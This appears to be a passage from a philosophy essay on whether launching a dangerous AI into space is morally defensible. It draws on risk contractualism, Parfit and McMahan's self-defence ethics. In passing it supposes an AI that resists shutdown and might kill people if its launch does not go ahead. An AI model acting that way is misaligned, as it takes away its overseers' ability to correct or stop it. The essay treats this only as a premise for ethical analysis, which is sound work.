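Under a more generous version, we consider what someone would choose without knowing which planet they lived on. Suppose every civilisation exiles one dangerous AI and on average receives one. If an exiled AI poses an 8% risk to whoever receives it, each civilisation lowers its danger at home from 10% to 3% but takes on 8% from a neighbour, so everyone ends up at 11% and would do better to keep their AIs at home. If the risk is 6%, everyone ends up at 9% and would accept the arrangement. This gives the same answer as adding up the harm, but it also gives the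 strangers a reason to care about the total. However, no such arrangement exists. A civilisation that never built a dangerous AI, or was wiped out before it could, would bear the risk and get nothing back.

A trustee is a real person or institution whose job is to look after someone who can't speak for themselves. In *The Morality of Interstellar Messaging*, DeMarines and Haramia (2020) want a global, accountable body to write and enforce rules for messaging, partly because future people can't defend their own interests. They argue that we should be careful even without proof that aliens exist, and that taking even a small risk is wrong if the possible harm is great enough. This last principle is hard to apply to exile, since keeping the AI might also risk great harm. Their trustees would also mainly protect humans from aliens, so exile would need separate trustees for the aliens.

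Trustees for the aliens would have a conflict of interest, because humans would appoint them and the AI might kill them if the launch did not go ahead. The aliens could not dismiss them for doing the job badly. In *Intentional astrobiological signaling and questions of causal impotence*, Haramia (2024) warns that speaking for others can very easily cause injustice, even with good intentions. She is discussing messages sent on behalf of other humans, and a trustee would know far less about aliens. A trustee might be most useful with a narrow task, such as blocking any launch that raised the aliens' risk, because this would not require guessing what the aliens valued.

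### Excuses that depend on not knowing

Haramia also answers METI supporters who say that stopping deliberate messages is pointless because Earth is already detectable. They might mean that the messages add too little to matter, or that aliens will certainly detect Earth anyway, just as a prisoner facing a firing squad will die even if one shooter refuses to fire. Haramia thinks we know too little about aliens to claim either. One message might make no difference, or it might be the only signal anyone notices.

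In her view, that uncertainty doesn't excuse the sender. If someone posts a guess online about who carried out a terrorist attack, the post may go unread or may ruin an innocent person's life. Posting it is reckless either way, because the poster can't know that it will be ignored. An AI company would likewise be responsible for sending its own AI, unless it had good evidence that other civilisations have probably met hostile AIs already or that somebody's AI is bound to escape.

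The astronomer Alan Penny made a different appeal to ignorance at the METI International workshop in 2017. He argued that aliens who heard from us might destroy us or might save us from destroying ourselves, and since we can't estimate the chance of either, we have no rational grounds for choosing between sending a message and staying silent. Even if the argument holds for messages, it does not carry over to exile, because the company's reason for launching the AI would be evidence that it was dangerous.

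### People who may never exist

If a hunter fires into a bush without knowing whether anyone is behind it, a person who is there still has rights. In the same way, a civilisation we haven't discovered has claims if it exists, even though we don't know whether it does.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting a complaint only by objective chance, meaning how likely an event really is, and not by our ignorance. On this view, the 8% chance that the AI attacks might be a good reason to discount the complaint, if it reflects real chance. A 50% doubt about whether the planet is inhabited would not be, because whether anyone lives there is already settled, and anyone who does faces the full 8%. But a company still has to decide what to do without knowing whether there is anyone to justify itself to. Adding up the harm has an advantage here, because the company can multiply the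 harm by its probability.

Someone who buries a bomb that goes off in a century can wrong people who have not yet been born. Much the same is true of a civilisation that will arise a million years from now, whatever people do.

It is harder to say what anyone owes to beings who would have existed if the AI had not prevented it. Suppose the AI strips a planet that has only microbes, where intelligent life would have evolved in a billion years. No person is harmed, so nobody can complain and nobody's rights are violated. Someone adding up welfare might still count the loss of an entire civilisation. Whether that is right depends on whether a happy life that never happens is a loss, which philosophers have argued about for decades. Contractualists would, oddly, object more strongly to an AI that killed one person than to one that prevented billions from being born.

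Derek Parfit's non-identity problem, set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), raises a similar difficulty about future people on Earth. Who is born depends on exactly when parents conceive, so any large decision soon changes who exists. Suppose people gave an AI the rest of the cosmos in exchange for keeping Earth. Someone born in 2400 might resent being confined to one planet. But without the bargain, different people would have met and had children, and that person would almost certainly never have been born. If their life is worth living, the bargain has not made them worse off.

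Parfit thought that when a choice changes who will live but not how many, the outcome is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. On this view, the bargain can be criticized even if it has no victim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related proposal by Joseph Bowen and James Goodrich that some acts affecting who exists can make a person liable to defensive force, even though the acts wrong nobody.

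The non-identity problem is much weaker for aliens. Nothing people do on Earth can affect who is born on a planet 300 light years away until a signal or probe gets there. Anyone the AI found on arrival would have existed anyway, so it could make them worse off in the ordinary sense, and in this one respect their complaint would be more straightforward than our great-grandchildren's.

### Turning a threat onto someone else

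McMahan (1994), in *Self-Defense and the Problem of the Innocent Attacker*, argues that there is a strong presumption against shifting harm from one person to another, even if this reduces the total harm. The presumption bears on people facing death, who may think they are entitled to push the danger away, wherever it goes. Its strength depends on how they shift the harm.

| What a person does | The same thing with an AI | How hard it is to justify |
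|---|---|---|
| Ducks, so that a threat hits someone behind them | Stands aside while the AI leaves by its own means | Usually permissible |
| Redirects the threat | Launches the only copy away from Earth | Hard, but possible if the harm to others is limited |
| Creates a new threat to a bystander | Launches one copy while another stays dangerous on Earth | Harder |
| Deliberately uses a bystander to save themselves | Sends the AI to an inhabited planet to keep it busy | Almost always wrong |

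The first column follows McMahan, and the second applies his distinctions to AI. Ducking is usually permissible because it allows harm to happen instead of causing it. Giving a superintelligence a spacecraft or negotiating its departure is more than standing aside, although the same reasoning might seem to favour simply letting it go.

McMahan thinks people may also be allowed to give their own lives some extra weight when they redirect a threat, as long as the harm to others isn't much greater than the harm they avoid. A person on Earth might therefore be forgiven for shifting 8 units of harm onto others to escape 7, but not for shifting 80. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that defenders of this preference struggle to explain what limits it, and why it would not allow a starving person to eat a baby.

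These allowances are for innocent people. According to McMahan, even ducking can be wrong for someone who is to blame for the threat. He imagines two miners trapped by a collapse, with too little air for both to last until help arrives. One of them caused the collapse in order to kill the other, and he has a small oxygen tank. McMahan thinks the innocent miner may take the tank, although the guilty one will die without it, because if someone has to suffer from a wrong, it should be the person who committed it. Ferzan (2013) makes a similar point in *Provocateurs* about Iago, who tricks Othello into killing Desdemona. If Iago could stop Othello by harming himself, he would be obliged to do so.

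An AI company can have special duties without being wicked. Some philosophers hold that people should bear the burdens of the risks they choose to take, even if they were careful. This would include a conscientious driver who loses control of her car through bad luck. Others think this is too harsh. Jonathan Quong argues that the driver keeps her usual rights because careful driving is justified by its overall benefits. Quong's defence would help an AI company less, since people on another planet get no benefit from its products.

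The company also can't plead necessity if it removed the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who destroys his own stun gun and can then stop an attacker only by shooting him dead. The man seems to have lost at least part of his excuse for the killing. If a company never built a reliable way to shut its AI down because doing so would have delayed a product, it would have little right to say later that exile was its only option.

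But most people on Earth did not build the AI. A child in Lagos is no more to blame for it than a child on another planet, and has just as strong a claim to protection. The makers' guilt therefore doesn't rule out a launch to save everyone else. However, because they are to blame, the makers should first try every option whose burden falls on them, such as deleting a product worth billions, paying for decades of secure storage, or sending their own staff into danger to cut the power. Governments that licensed the project and investors who profited from it should share that burden.

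### Where the theories disagree

The table applies the main theories to launches that lower each Earth dweller's chance of being killed from 10% to 3%. Each planet has the same population as Earth.

| Who else is at risk | Total harm (without launch → with launch) | Does the total allow it? | Is it a clear lesser evil? | Would ex ante contractualism allow it? | Would their representative accept? |
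|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, now or later | 10 → 3 | Yes | No one is harmed | Yes | No one to represent |
| One planet, 1% | 10 → 4 | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| One planet, 6% | 10 → 9 | Yes | No | Yes, narrowly | No |
| One planet, 8% | 10 → 11 | No | No | No | No |
| Ten planets, 2% each | 10 → 23 | No | No | Yes | No |
| A settlement of 1,000 people, 8% | 10 → just over 3 | Yes | Probably | No | No |
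| One planet whose risk falls from 8% to 4% | 18 → 7 | Yes | No one is made worse off | Yes | Yes |

All the theories allow a launch that puts nobody else at risk or makes everyone safer. They all reject the launch in the fourth row, where a stranger loses more than anyone on Earth gains and the total rises. Between those cases, the answer depends mainly on whether small gains to many people can outweigh a large loss to a few. None of them treats the strangers' silence as agreement.

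The table compares only launching the AI and leaving it as it is. If the company could delete every copy, even the launches in the second and third rows would be hard to defend on any of these views, because deletion could make Earth safer without endangering anyone else, and only the AI might be worse off.

### If the AI has interests

Nobody knows whether an AI can have interests that matter for its own sake. A system trained on human writing will talk about fear and loneliness whether or not it feels anything, so its words are poor evidence. Resistance to shutdown doesn't settle the question either, because almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep running. But no accepted test would show that an AI feels nothing.

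If the AI has no interests, deletion wrongs nobody. If it does, the three options would affect it very differently:

- Deletion would end its existence, though it need not be painful. Switching the AI off and keeping the weights would be closer to an indefinite sleep, as long as somebody might one day wake it.
- Confinement would keep it alive and within reach, and its keepers could improve its conditions or correct its goals. But it could also mean centuries of frustration, which might be worse than deletion.
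- Exile would give it the most freedom, if its spacecraft could gather energy and repair itself. In a craft that could not, it would run down alone in the dark.

Suppose deleting the AI would do it 5 units of harm, if it has interests, and would remove the danger to everyone else. Even if the AI certainly had interests, deletion would do much less harm than a launch that left a total of 11 units. If nobody lived at the destination, however, the launch would leave only 3 units, all on Earth, and would be the better choice if the chance that the AI had interests was above 60%. The figure of 5 units is invented, and deleting a mind with millions of copies might do it far more harm.

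Those who pose a threat also usually have a weaker claim to protection than bystanders. Some philosophers say people lose their protection against defensive harm only if they are to blame for the threat, while others say being responsible for it, or merely causing it, is enough. Michael Otsuka counts people as responsible if they are of sound mind, control what they do and know that it is dangerous. A superintelligence might meet all three conditions, though it would not have chosen the goals its training gave it.

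The AI might instead be like a person whom the wind blows down a well towards someone trapped at the bottom. Thomson thinks the trapped person may kill the falling person. Otsuka disagrees, because the falling person is no more responsible for the danger than a bystander. Even on Otsuka's view, the AI would have no stronger claim to protection than the strangers whom its exile would endanger. Sparing one innocent being by putting a planet of others at risk would be hard to justify to them.

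People would still not be free to treat the AI however they liked. Defensive harm is justified only when necessary, so if storing the AI's weights offline were as safe as erasing them, people should store them. The makers would also owe it more than a stranger would, because they created it and gave it goals that put it in conflict with everyone else. They might have to pay for decent conditions in confinement, or for research into whether it could be safely corrected and released.

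Of everyone exile might affect, only the AI and the people on Earth could be asked. The AI might well prefer a spacecraft to a vault, and if it has interests, that preference should count for something. But it could not consent on behalf of anyone it might meet.
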